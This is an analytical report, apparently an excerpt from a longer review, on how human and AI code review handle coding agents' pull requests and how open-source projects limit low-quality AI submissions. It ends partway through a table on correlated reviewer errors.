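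The number comes from *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), which defines its terms narrowly. A "conversation" is a thread of comments attached to a particular block of changed code, and a "round" is one comment. The threads came from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025, and only 6,519 of them, or 2.3%, began with a person reviewing an agent's code. Threads in which people reviewed human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so the increase is about one extra comment in every five threads.

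The extra comments were largely exchanges with the agent. In one 16-turn thread, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request, and the agent agreed but later said it could not create one. When people reviewed human-written code, 47.6% of threads led to a related code change without any exchange with an AI agent. For agents' code, only 17.5% of threads led to such a change straight after the reviewer's opening comments, and two thirds continued with a reply from the agent.

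Zhong and colleagues could only study places where someone had commented, so their data excludes pull requests approved without comment. This is enough to reconcile the two findings. For example, suppose 80 of 100 human pull requests are discussed and take three days each, while the other 20 merge in five hours. The average is about 2.4 days. If only 20 of 100 agent pull requests are discussed, each taking 20% longer than a discussed human one, and the other 80 merge in five hours, the average is about 0.9 days, even though every discussed change took longer.

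The results from He and colleagues fit this explanation. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, and after adjusting for size, those with the AI label drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge. The number of revision rounds didn't differ. The average number of comments on a developer's pull requests also rose after the target was set, but the share of pull requests that received a review with comments fell, so the comments were probably concentrated on fewer changes.

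Also, some of those comments are instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing check, rather than judgements of the code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, used a set of text-matching rules to sort human comments on GitHub. In repositories that had pull requests from both agents and humans, such instructions made up 26% of human comments on agents' changes and under 2% of those on human changes. Agents' pull requests were slightly more likely to have a recorded review (71% compared with 65%) because AI reviewers were more active on them. About 30% of either kind had a human reviewer.

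People wrote a little over half as many comments on a reviewed agent change as on a reviewed human one, excluding instructions to AI tools and automated systems. Even that count includes remarks such as "thanks". Zhong and colleagues found that requests for clarification made up 31% of reviewers' opening comments on human-written code but only 17% on agents' code. Reviewers may see little point in asking an agent why it did something, but those questions were one of the ways a team came to understand its own software.

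### How to tell efficient review from superficial review

More silent approvals, quicker merges and fewer comments per line could result from either efficient or superficial review, so the counts above cannot distinguish between the two. Reviewers have become more efficient if they skip only the changes where a careful reading would have found nothing, but their review is superficial if they skip changes without knowing which ones they can safely skip.

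A company could check whether silent approvals miss serious problems by reviewing some changes twice. It would pick pull requests at random from those approved without comment and ask a second person to examine each one thoroughly, without knowing the original decision. At 45 minutes each, 40 changes would take 30 hours. If the second reviewers found almost nothing serious, approving without comment was probably a sensible use of time. Doing the same for changes that had drawn comments would show whether the original reviewers had picked the right changes to focus on.

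A company could also work backwards from failures. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues for AI companies to look up how much human and automated review each known defect had received, and how long it went unnoticed. This covers serious incidents that reverts miss, but it takes months and finds only the defects that surface. The company would also need to compare changes of similar risk, because reviewers should spend more time on dangerous code, which will still fail more often.

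Reading time alone is an unreliable measure of how carefully someone reviewed a change. Approving a thousand changed lines in one minute is hard to defend, but a reviewer who approves a change in two minutes may have written the surrounding code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* similarly notes that records of review activity give limited evidence of the criteria reviewers never write down.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly, through comprehension audits at AI companies. Independent auditors would ask whoever directed a piece of work and accepted the results to explain it without help from AI. If that person couldn't, releases that depend on the work would stop until they could. A company could also put the same questions to the person who approved the pull request.

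The audits do not have to cover everything. If a share f of all work would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A 99% chance of finding a failure takes 17 audits if a quarter of the work would fail, and 90 if one piece in twenty would.

Nobody has yet tried these audits at an AI company, and a reviewer could understand a change well and still miss a bug in it. In one of the invented cases Bodkin and colleagues use to explain the grading, an engineer passes despite a flawed analysis of an odd test result, because the engineer can explain what was done and admits the gap when questioned. A company that used these audits would therefore need the second reviews too.

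## How open-source projects screen and limit outside pull requests

Volunteer projects can rarely pay for more review, so many try to give their reviewers fewer changes to read. They restrict who may submit, cap how many pull requests one person can have open, ask contributors to disclose AI use, set conditions that a pull request must meet before anyone reviews it, and close some submissions with little or no reading. These rules save maintainers' time but also turn away some people who would have sent good work. Whether the rules are worthwhile depends partly on how bad the queue was before.

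### How much of the queue is poor

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects, surveyed 234 contributors and maintainers about generative AI, with sponsorship from the software company Red Hat. Respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were "AI slop", maintainers' term for low-quality AI-generated submissions (Carter, 2026, *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*). The estimate was 31% for projects with more than 50 contributors.

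These figures are respondents' estimates, not counts of pull requests. The 234 respondents include contributors as well as maintainers, so the figure for large projects comes from only part of a small sample. The definition is also loose. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* describes the same share as "low quality or AI-generated", which would include competent work written with AI.

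The survey's other answers help explain why maintainers want limits. The Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* reports that 59% of maintainers see growing contributions, and 69% do in large projects. Carter adds that 64% of large projects' maintainers blame AI-assisted contributions for longer reviews, and that burnout has replaced code quality as their main worry. Contributors estimate that AI saves them 58% of their time on writing code, while maintainers' largest savings, on discussing and evaluating proposals, are about a quarter.

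Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, counted the pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop. They searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub repositories for pull request titles containing "slop", "ai junk" or "ai spam", because maintainers often rename a pull request they consider slop. They also searched for labels such as "ai-pr" and "rejected ai". The search found 1,959 pull requests opened by the end of July 2026. One of the researchers read them all and removed 173 false matches, such as those in projects where "slop" meant something else, leaving 1,786 pull requests in 76 repositories.

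Fewer than 1% of the repositories had a flagged pull request, which is hard to reconcile with a quarter of all submissions being slop. But the search misses projects that close such pull requests without using any of the search terms, and Raskin and colleagues treat their count as a lower bound. The survey figure may also be too high, because people struggling with slop may be more likely to respond. The true share is probably somewhere between the two, and it varies widely between projects. The median affected repository had four or five flagged pull requests, while two Python projects had 42% of the total. Hugging Face's machine-learning library, transformers, had 454, and Click, a library for building command-line programs, had 291.

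The first flagged pull request dates from July 2024. Raskin and colleagues place the start of the increase in mid-2025, although only 13 pull requests were flagged that September. The monthly count jumped to 50 in October, fell back, and then climbed from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May. It was 327 in June and 335 in July, the last month of data, so it seems to have levelled off after May rather than peaked. Some of the increase may come from the spread of the term "AI slop", since maintainers could not apply the label before the term was in use.

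### Who may submit

A project can save the most time by refusing all outside pull requests. When GitHub introduced settings for this in February 2026, it suggested using them during critical phases of development, which implies that a project would later accept outside pull requests again. GitHub still offers temporary limits on who can interact with a public repository.

Machine Herald (2026), a news site that publishes AI-written articles, reports that Steve Ruiz closed his drawing tool, tldraw, to outside pull requests because he concluded that maintainers could generate fixes faster than they could review AI-assisted ones from outsiders. This makes sense when an outsider only passes on an agent's output, because a maintainer could give an agent the same task and would know better what to ask for. Someone still has to check the result, so maintainers save less work than it may seem. Mostly,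 they avoid having to explain the project to a stranger, wait for revisions or wonder about the sender's motives.

The argument is weaker when the outsider knows something the maintainers don't. For example, someone who owns an unusual printer can test a fix that an agent can't test for a maintainer without that printer. Closing pull requests may also move the problem to bug reports, and GitHub is already developing caps on those.

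*Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an older study by Pinto and colleagues, which found that casual contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote under 2% of the commits. A project that shuts them out would lose very little code at first, but it would also lose about half of its contributors, some of whom might have become maintainers.

Ghostty, a terminal program, still accepts outside work, but on stricter terms. Its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, introduced a zero-tolerance policy in January 2026, and Machine Herald quotes him calling it "an anti-idiot stance" rather than an anti-AI one. Raskin and colleagues cite Ghostty as an example of a project where someone must vouch for a new contributor. This requirement stops most drive-by submissions before anyone has to look at the code, but capable newcomers who know nobody in the project must first find someone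 to vouch for them. Contributors who have been vouched for can still submit code without reading it.

### How many changes one person may have open

In June 2026, GitHub (2026) introduced a milder option, which lets a project limit how many pull requests a person without write access can have open at once. Anyone who reaches the limit has to close one, or get one merged, before opening another. Projects can put trusted contributors on a bypass list without giving them write access. In August, GitHub let organisations apply one limit to all their repositories (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

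Pull requests that a person delegates to Copilot or another agent count toward that person's cap. Drafts, which the author has marked as unfinished, do not count. In GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, Ashley Wolf, who runs the company's open-source programmes, argues that a cap makes contributors choose which of their changes they most want reviewed. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT says there that it is much easier to want to look at a pull request when its author hasn't just opened five or ten bad ones. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a tool for installing software, had a problem with enthusiastic users submitting many changes that each needed nearly the same review, and AI made it worse.

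These maintainers know their own queues, but GitHub chose their comments to promote the feature and gives no before-and-after figures. The slop study suggests that a cap would often hold back few pull requests. Its 1,786 pull requests came from 1,074 people, and the median author sent one. At Click, 256 people sent the 291 flagged pull requests. Even if all of them had been open at once, a cap of one per person would have held back only 35 (12%). At transformers, where 298 people sent 454, it would have held back at most 156 (34%). A cap is useful against the few people who send many pull requests, one of whom sent 52 across the dataset.

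A cap also limits how many changes a person can have open at once, rather than how many they can send in a month. By Little's law, someone with at most K changes open, each staying open for an average time W, can submit changes at a long-run rate of at most K/W. Flagged pull requests that closed without a merge stayed open for 3.25 days on average, so with a cap of two, their author could keep sending about four a week. A careful contributor to a project that takes five weeks to decide could send only two every five weeks. Unless maintainers keep the bypass list up to date, the cap slows down contributors whose work they review at length more than those whose work they reject quickly.

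Contributors can also evade a cap by using a second account or by combining several changes into one large pull request, which is harder to review. GitHub concedes that a cap in each repository does not stop someone from opening pull requests across hundreds of projects, and it is exploring controls for that. Still, a cap is easy to try and does little harm to someone making a first contribution. In August, Linda Karlovská suggested a cap of perhaps two or three open pull requests per user for GRASS, an open-source mapping program (Karlovská (2026), in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*).

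### What contributors must disclose

Most project policies on AI allow its use under certain conditions. In the Linux Foundation survey, 35% of projects had a policy that permitted AI-assisted contributions, and 10% banned them. Another 23% planned a policy, and 32% neither had nor planned one. Of the existing policies, 76% required disclosure, and the same share required contributors to test and review their own work.

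According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Hora and Robbes looked for written policies in the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories and found them in 118, a much lower rate than the survey's. Of those policies, 78% permitted AI assistance, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure. The difference may be because the survey's respondents come disproportionately from projects that have had to think about AI, or because they count rules that a researcher would not find in the repository.

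Maintainers seem to like disclosure rules. In early results from a survey by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts projects that companies use to run online services, more than half of respondents wanted contributors always to disclose AI assistance, and another 20% wanted it in specific cases (CNCF (2026)). Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, disclose it by adding a standard "Assisted-by:" line to the commit message, naming the AI tool and model. The line takes a few seconds to write and stays in the project's history, so someone who later discovers that a model makes a particular mistake can search for other changes made with it. Reviewers can't tell from the line whether a person understood the code.

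AI disclosure only works if contributors provide it. Of the flagged pull requests in the slop study, 13.9% disclosed AI use from the start and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. The remaining 84.5% never did. They didn't necessarily all break a rule, because many projects don't require disclosure and some authors may not have used AI. Maintainers may also be less likely to call something slop if its author was open about using AI, which would lower the disclosure rate in this sample. About one in five contributors in the Linux Foundation survey said they never mention AI use.

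Contributors have a reason not to disclose that they used AI. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who had experience of code review. They were recruited from repositories with known agent activity, other mature open-source projects and LinkedIn. Of the respondents, 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. They rated how likely they were to accept various changes without asking for more explanation, assuming that automated checks had passed.

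| Type of change | Likely to accept if human-authored | Likely to accept if AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Reorganised code that should behave as before | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Login or other security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The reviewers always answered about human changes first, and the question about AI changes put more emphasis on needing a human explanation. The researchers therefore treat these gaps as an upper bound on the effect of AI authorship alone. But even a smaller gap would mean that newcomers who disclose AI use are treated less generously than those who delete the co-author line. Disclosure rules would work better if reviewers used the information to decide what to check and did not hold it against the contributor. Rules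 may change behaviour, since Chen and colleagues, also cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, found more disclosure in repositories with explicit AI policies.

Some projects ban AI-generated code. Gentoo, a volunteer-built version of Linux, voted in 2024 to forbid contributions made with AI language tools because of concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. The same year, NetBSD, another volunteer-built operating system, told its developers to presume AI-generated code was tainted and not to commit any without written approval from its core team. Raskin and colleagues also mention bans at Click and at Codeberg, a code-hosting site.

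A ban addresses the copyright concern, which better tests could not, and it spares maintainers from arguing about each case. But maintainers often can't tell who has broken it. In the slop study, they cited a definite trace, such as an AI's signature on a commit, in only seven cases. In 117 cases, they said only that the change looked AI-generated. A ban enforced this way excludes contributors who are honest about using AI, misses those who hide it carefully, and occasionally penalizes someone whose own writing resembles a chatbot's.

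Other projects have narrower rules. The transformers library doesn't accept AI-generated code in a first contribution, and pip-tools, a tool for managing Python packages, forbids automatic submission. The code checker typescript-eslint accepts AI-generated code but requires a person to write the description. This lets maintainers check with little effort whether the contributor can explain the change, but it is harder on people who used AI because their English is poor.

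### What earns a first look

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, only 19.2% of reviewers said they used the same criteria to decide which pull requests to review whether or not AI had written the change. The most common extra condition was that automated checks pass first (66.5%), followed by a clear description (56.9%). Some reviewers (41.8%) also wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code.

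The survey also asked reviewers what made them postpone or skip an AI-authored change. The most common reason was a vague, generic description, chosen by 64.9%. Very large pull requests that the author had not split up were chosen by 51.0%, as were missing tests for changed behaviour. Only 8.4% said they tried to review everything fairly regardless of such problems.

These conditions are reasonable, but the slop study suggests that the easiest ones to automate would catch relatively little. Maintainers cited a failed build, meaning the program or its checks did not run properly, in just 42 cases. The checks may never have started on many newcomers' pull requests, because a maintainer had to approve the checks first. Two thirds of the flagged pull requests linked to a related issue (the project's record of a bug or request), so a rule that requires only a link would let most of them through.

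A size limit would not help much either. The median flagged pull request had one commit and changed 37 lines in two files. Gousios and colleagues found the same median numbers of commits and files for ordinary pull requests in 2014, long before coding agents. A limit would catch the few enormous submissions that raise the average to nearly 1,800 lines.

Reviewers trust what a newcomer does during the review more than the newcomer's GitHub profile. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 82.4% of reviewers rated a professional response to first feedback as highly influential when a newcomer submits an AI-authored change, and 81.2% said the same of testing evidence beyond "it works for me". Only 23.4% gave that much weight to an active GitHub profile. Newcomers can respond well to feedback without a track record, but reviewers see that response, the most trusted of these signs, only after they have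 spent time on the change.

Refined GitHub, a browser extension that changes how GitHub looks, has a bot that closes pull requests without proof of testing, such as a screenshot. An honest contributor can provide one in a minute, and maintainers don't have to read the submission before that. The rule suits a program whose changes are visible on screen, but it would be useless for a change to how a database stores its files. An agent that can operate a browser can also take a screenshot.

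If reviewers suspected that a newcomer's pull request was a drive-by AI submission, 55.6% would ask the author to demonstrate understanding before they reviewed it. Some would want the author to discuss the issue before opening a pull request (38.1%) or would set a higher standard than for established contributors (33.1%), and 12.6% would close a pull request that looked like unmodified AI output.

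The survey answers describe more patience than projects seem to show. Hora and colleagues, also cited in the paper, found that aggressive closure was the most common countermeasure in 281 AI policies. As the researchers acknowledge, people may describe themselves as more patient than they are. It is also easier to say in a survey that you would talk with a contributor than to do so dozens of times a week.

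### What maintainers close with little explanation

Of the 1,786 flagged pull requests, 97.9% were closed without being merged. Maintainers closed about nine in ten of these, and bots or the submitters closed the rest. Another 11 were merged, and 27 were still open when Raskin and colleagues collected the data. Gousios and colleagues found that projects merged about 85% of ordinary pull requests. The difference in merge rates is weak evidence that maintainers identify slop correctly, because people rarely merge something they have just labelled slop.

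The paper's abstract gives the typical time to closure as "within three days", which is roughly the average for unmerged pull requests, but the median is 6.5 hours. The median flagged pull request had one comment, including comments from bots. These records don't show how many of the pull requests maintainers read, because a maintainer can look at one, see within ten seconds that it rewrites half the program, and close it without commenting.

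The researchers sorted maintainers' stated reasons into categories, and one pull request could have several. The table lists the most common ones and a few that a project could check more objectively.

| Reason a maintainer gave | All projects | Without transformers and Click |
|---|---|---|
| None | 439 | 100 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| Made no sense to the maintainer | 122 | 99 |
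| Looked AI-generated | 117 | 79 |
| Had no value to the project | 92 | 73 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 87 |
| The author's profile | 82 | 68 |
| Duplicated another pull request | 76 | 48 |
| Lacked evidence of testing | 67 | 64 |
| Did not fix the problem | 64 | 56 |
| Failed to build | 42 | 40 |

Raskin and colleagues count 439 pull requests for which maintainers gave no reason, about a quarter of the 1,779 they could still examine. They describe this as most of the pull requests, perhaps meaning that it is the largest category. The count may be incomplete, because the reasons in their full table add up to fewer than 1,779 even though some pull requests have more than one. More than three quarters of the unexplained cases came from transformers and Click. In the other 74 projects, maintainers gave no reason for only about one flagged pull request in ten.

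The researchers suggest that the silence may come from fatigue. A maintainer who has closed 30 similar changes may see no point in writing to an author who will paste the reply into a chatbot. The researchers also mention that a project might have decided not to answer such submissions, or might discuss them in private.

Some of the closures were surely mistakes, but the data can't show how many. Only 4.1% of pull request authors protested, which the researchers treat as partial reassurance. Silence is weak evidence that the label was right, though, because a newcomer who wrote the code by hand and saw it labelled slop might just leave. In 12 cases, maintainers included all or part of the change in another pull request, so a few of the flagged submissions contained something the project wanted.

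Closing a pull request without explanation hurts an honest newcomer more than rejecting it with a reason, because the newcomer doesn't learn what to do differently. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a survey by Steinmacher and colleagues of people whose pull requests were not accepted. About 30% said the experience had demotivated them or discouraged them from contributing again. A standard message can reduce this harm with almost no effort. Electron, a toolkit for building desktop programs, uses a bot that closes pull requests and invites authors to resubmit if they think it made an error. Careless contributors can resubmit too, but most of the flagged authors in the study appear only once.

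### Whether limits judge the sender or the code

Critics can object that many of these limits depend on who sent the change, not on the code. A project that accepts changes only from collaborators will miss a stranger's correct fix for the leap-year bug. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 20 of the 129 people who gave usable answers about fairness wanted the same standard for every pull request, whoever or whatever wrote it.

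Defenders of limits reply that checking whether the code is correct takes the most work. A maintainer who must read a whole change to decide whether it deserves review saves no time, and has less time for other contributors who are waiting. One reviewer in the survey called it unfair for a change to save its author ten minutes but take up an hour of the reviewer's time. Many respondents thought stricter handling was fair if the reason was missing effort or evidence rather than the use of AI.

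The objection is strongest against blanket closures and the 82 cases where maintainers cited the author's profile. It is much weaker against requests for a screenshot, which everyone can meet and which concern the change itself. Caps on open pull requests fall in between, because they restrict people without write access regardless of the quality of their changes but still let a newcomer submit a first change.

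How much a project should tolerate such unfairness depends on how many bad submissions it gets. Suppose a rule blocks 80% of bad submissions and 20% of good ones, and a maintainer would otherwise spend five minutes glancing at each. If only one in ten is good, as Edo estimated for AI-generated pull requests, the rule blocks 72 bad submissions and 2 good ones out of every 100. This saves the maintainer 370 minutes, or about three hours for each good submission lost, which many overworked maintainers would accept.

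If a quarter of submissions are bad, as the Linux Foundation estimates, and the rest are good, the same rule blocks 20 bad submissions and 15 good ones. It saves maintainers only 175 minutes, or about 12 minutes for each good submission lost, which is a poor trade. The saving rises to about 72 minutes per good submission lost if maintainers can't recognise the bad ones at a glance and would have spent another 45 minutes on each. The case for crude limits is therefore much weaker for the average project in the survey than for one that receives slop in bulk.

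The increase in bad submissions may already be hurting newcomers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Afroz et al.) studied 294 repositories and found that the merge rate of one-time contributors was 18% lower than expected without the rise in AI-generated contributions. Maintainers could be correctly rejecting worse code, giving strangers less patience than before, or both. The merge rate alone can't separate these causes.

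Contributors who do get in may need more help. In the Linux Foundation survey, 71% of maintainers agreed that AI lowers the barrier to contributing, but 46% said that it increases newcomers' need for mentoring. Carter reports that 22% said it reduces that need, while ITmedia's *「PRの25％はゴミコードだが、生成AIはOSS参加の障壁を下げた」 疲弊するメンテナンス現場に生じた“摩擦* (2026), a Japanese report on the survey, gives 32%. By either figure, more people saw an increased need than a reduced one, and the same maintainers who are trying to reduce their reading would have to do the mentoring.

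A project could use random checks, like those a company could run on its silent approvals, to estimate how many worthwhile pull requests its rules reject. It could fully review, say, twenty randomly chosen pull requests that it would normally close. If three turned out to be worth merging, the project would have reason to loosen its rules. A project that has turned off outside pull requests would have to reopen them for a while to run this check, because it has no rejected submissions to sample.

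## Using AI to review changes before a person does

Most limits that volunteer projects set save reading time by turning changes away. A project can also have an AI model read each change before a person does, as many companies now do. At the company He and colleagues studied, most pull requests were getting an AI review by April 2026.

AI reviewers do four jobs. They summarise a change for the person about to read it, look for defects, prioritise the review queue, and approve changes so that nobody has to read them. A team can use AI for any of these jobs without the others. The main dispute is about approval.

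### What an AI reviewer receives and returns

Suppose the calendar program's maintainer asks Copilot to review the leap-year fix. Copilot reads the change along with any instruction files in the repository, where maintainers can explain which odd-looking patterns are intentional and which parts of the code need closer review. It can also use tools connected to it, for example to look up a bug report mentioned in the change's description. According to GitHub's documentation, a review usually takes less than 30 seconds.

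Copilot comments on particular lines, often with a correction the maintainer can apply in a few clicks. Since September, each review has also included an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. By default, neither the comments nor the assessment counts toward the project's required approvals, so the maintainer still decides which comments are right, what the author has to change and whether to merge. He can reply to a comment, but the reply won't reach Copilot, and when it reviews the next version, it may repeat a comment he has already dismissed.

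### Summaries and queue order

Developers mostly use AI to understand changes. Of the 996 developers who told Newman and colleagues how they used it, 79% used it to understand a pull request or guide their reading. Interviewees asked for summaries, line-by-line walkthroughs and answers to specific questions, especially when a change was large or in an unfamiliar part of the code. Only 23% of the 996 let AI post comments without editing them first. A quarter used it to decide which parts of a pull request to look at first, and 13% used it to rank the pull requests themselves.

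A mistake in the ranking usually just delays a change, but if a project's queue never empties, the changes at the bottom may never get a review. A summary that leaves out a dangerous line can do more harm, because it gives the reviewer no reason to look there, whereas a wrong comment points to a line the reviewer can check. Of the developers asked about problems with AI review, 46% said they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. The survey found helpful strategies for the other main problems, but not for this one.

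Of the 2,590 respondents, 82% had used AI for review. Asked how it had affected their reviewing, 78% said it had raised the quality and 4% said it had lowered it. It had made reviewing faster according to 68%, and slower according to 11%. Yet those who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests than those who didn't.

The interviews suggest that reviewers turn to AI because they are already overloaded. A survey at one point in time can't show how much longer their queues would be without it, so AI review may still save a lot of time. But the results give little reason to expect that buying a review tool will eliminate the backlog.

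### How many defects AI reviewers find

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 pull requests (from 98 open-source repositories) that each contained a bug people had later confirmed and fixed. In half of them, a reviewer had noticed the bug before the merge, and in the other half, someone had found it only afterwards. The AI reviewer received the repository as it was at the time, the change, and its title and description, with no hint that there was a bug. It listed its findings in order of severity, and it succeeded if a majority of three AI models judged that the bug was among the top five.

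The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7%. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those they caught afterwards.

The 64.2% is probably the best evidence for AI review, because those bugs had got past whatever human review there was. But many of the bugs and their fixes have been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training. On 800 more tasks from one company's private code, performance dropped by up to 25.5%. Yang and colleagues attribute part of this drop to harder bugs, since more of the private bugs couldn't be confirmed from the diff alone.

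AI reviewers also did worse on large or mixed changes and on bugs that depended on distant parts of the program. People find these hard too. The AI reviewers mostly read and searched the code, and even Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its steps. Some reviewers made mistakes because they relied on a misleading description or code comment.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower detection rates. On its 584 pull requests with known defects, the strongest systems found about a third, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. The two studies used different bugs and different sets of reviewers, so both results may be right, but a team can't assume that its tool will find 72% of its bugs. Yang and colleagues recommend that teams build a similar test from their own bug history.

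These detection rates also ignore false alarms, so an AI reviewer that lists one real bug and four imaginary ones gets full credit. *CR-Bench* (2026), the earlier version of the second benchmark, describes a trade-off in which reviewers either miss serious defects or find more of them but also make many useless comments.

### How much of the feedback is useful

Companies that sell AI reviewers suggest that their products can handle most pull requests without people. For example, Qodo reported in 2025 that 80% of pull requests received no human comments when its customers turned on AI review. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) checked this kind of claim against 3,109 pull requests from the AIDev dataset. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 that had comments only from automated reviewers, compared with 68.4% of the 1,176 that had comments only from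 people. They closed 34.9% of the first group and 21.6% of the second without merging, and the rest were still open.

These numbers don't show that automated review makes a change less likely to be merged. People tend to comment on changes they might want, so a pull request with only a bot's comments may be one that no maintainer cared about. The automated reviewers in this comparison also couldn't approve or reject changes.

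Chowdhury and colleagues also measured "signal", the share of an automated reviewer's comments that raised something important, such as a crash, a security flaw or a maintenance problem. Among the 98 closed pull requests with only automated comments, 60.2% had a signal of 30% or less. They conclude that noise contributed to the closures, but they didn't measure the signal in the merged pull requests, which may have been just as noisy. They also identified important comments partly by keywords, so a correct remark about leap years could count as noise. And 36 of the 98 had comments from GitHub's security scanner, which isn't a general reviewer.

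Their data also predate the recent improvement in detection, but developers still complained to Newman and colleagues in the summer of 2026. 54% of those asked said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 53% said the comments were too long or complex that often. Smaller shares often saw nitpicking (42%) or inaccurate comments (35%). This is compatible with most of them finding AI helpful, because a tool that misses a lot can still catch things that a tired person would not.

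Checking useless comments takes reviewers' time. Suppose an AI reviewer leaves five comments on each change, and each takes two minutes to check. At the hypothetical project with 20 reviewer-hours a week, a 45-minute review would then take 55 minutes, and capacity would fall from 26.7 changes a week to 21.8, unless the comments saved at least ten minutes of reading per change.

AutoGPT switched off a bot that commented on every failed check because checks failed so often. According to GitHub, AutoGPT kept a test system in which eight agents run the whole program and upload screenshots. This gives reviewers evidence they can't get from the diff, but it is so expensive that the project uses it only on very small or very large pull requests.

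### Vercel's agents and their backlog

In *Building a software factory for AI SDK* (Grammel and Dodds, 2026), the web-hosting company Vercel describes how it went further with AI SDK, its open-source toolkit for building AI programs. By late June 2026, the project had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests. Vercel built a separate agent for each task, such as reproducing a bug, fixing it or reviewing the fix.

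In July, for example, a user asked for a way to exclude certain websites from an AI model's web searches. One agent classified this as a feature request. Another confirmed that the option didn't exist by writing a small program that failed without it, and then drafted a specification. A third agent wrote the code and ran a real search with Wikipedia blocked, and a fourth reviewed the change, rated its risks as low or absent, and approved it. Grammel then read the evidence and the code and merged the change himself.

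A person on the team merges every change, but how closely they review it depends on the risk. A documentation fix gets a quick glance, while a new public feature that other programs will rely on gets a deep review. The agents mainly take over investigating and preparing changes, so the reviewer starts with evidence.

After about four weeks, the agents were writing 25–35% of the pull requests that the project merged each week, and open issues had fallen from 1,022 to 844. Grammel and Dodds give no later count of open pull requests, so readers can't tell whether the backlog of almost 800 shrank. They also don't say how many of the merged changes later needed repairs. Vercel also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the hosting services that the system runs on.

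In *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026), Grammel says that the team comes to trust a particular agent setup after it has fixed many bugs of one kind. A stranger's agent has no such record. Astro, a toolkit for building websites, has a similar system that asks the user who reported a problem to confirm the fix before a maintainer looks at it. This is useful because the user can provide evidence that doesn't come from a model.

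### The case for ending human inspection

Practitioners agree more that AI speeds up review than that it improves software. Agarwal and colleagues sampled 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads about code review, had AI models extract the claims, and combined these into a diagram of 67 causal relationships. Practitioners report that full automation lets a team review more changes with less waiting, but they dispute its effects on code quality and security. They say AI assistance makes human reviewers more capable, but that a reviewer who looks only at high-level questions gradually stops understanding the code, even if he is attentive. They also blame automated review for weakening shared ownership and knowledge transfer. Agarwal and colleagues present these findings as a theory to test because they reflect what people believe, and some of those people sell review tools.

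*The End of Code Review*, by Martin Monperrus of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, takes the most optimistic position. It bases its argument on earlier research and reports no new experiment.

He starts from the premise that agents can serve every goal of review more cheaply than people. His evidence on defects includes SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports, where agents went from fixing under 2% of the bugs to over 70% in about two years. Fixing a reported bug is different from noticing an unreported one, so the results from Yang and colleagues are better evidence for his premise. For passing on knowledge, he proposes that agents write explanations on demand, but these work only if someone reads them. He lists team awareness among the goals but doesn't explain how an agent would serve it. He also concedes that teams would lose informal conversations and need something like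 pair programming to replace them.

His next premise is that human review of agents' code provides little real assurance, because reviewers tend to approve whatever looks right. The rise in silent approvals at the company He and colleagues studied makes this plausible. In open projects, though, Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 toward the rate for human pull requests, about 14%, by early 2026. This share doesn't measure how carefully people read the changes they reviewed.

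He also argues, as Bhati does, that human review can't keep up with agents' output, though a project may want that limit.

Monperrus's last premise is that human review is no longer worth the time it takes. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on it, and as agents improve, fewer defects remain for a person to find. But he doesn't estimate how much harm a missed defect does. It might waste a few minutes in a calendar program but do a great deal of harm in a payment system. Even Claude Opus 5 missed about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught.

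The paper's conclusion is milder than its title. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. He and people who want to match review to risk therefore disagree mainly about how many changes count as risky and whether the reviewing agents are reliable enough to handle the rest.

### When two reviewers miss the same defect

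Bhati asks what independent evidence remains if one model writes a change and another approves it. If both were trained on similar code, they may miss the same problems. Monperrus accepts that this can happen, and suggests requiring agreement among several review agents built on different models.

How much a second reviewer adds depends on the correlation between the two reviewers' errors. If each reviewer misses a share p of defects and their errors have correlation r, both miss a given defect with probability p² + r × p × (1 − p). The table uses p = 20%.

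| Correlation of errors (r) | Both reviewers miss | Extra defects the second one catches, per 100 | Three reviewers all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
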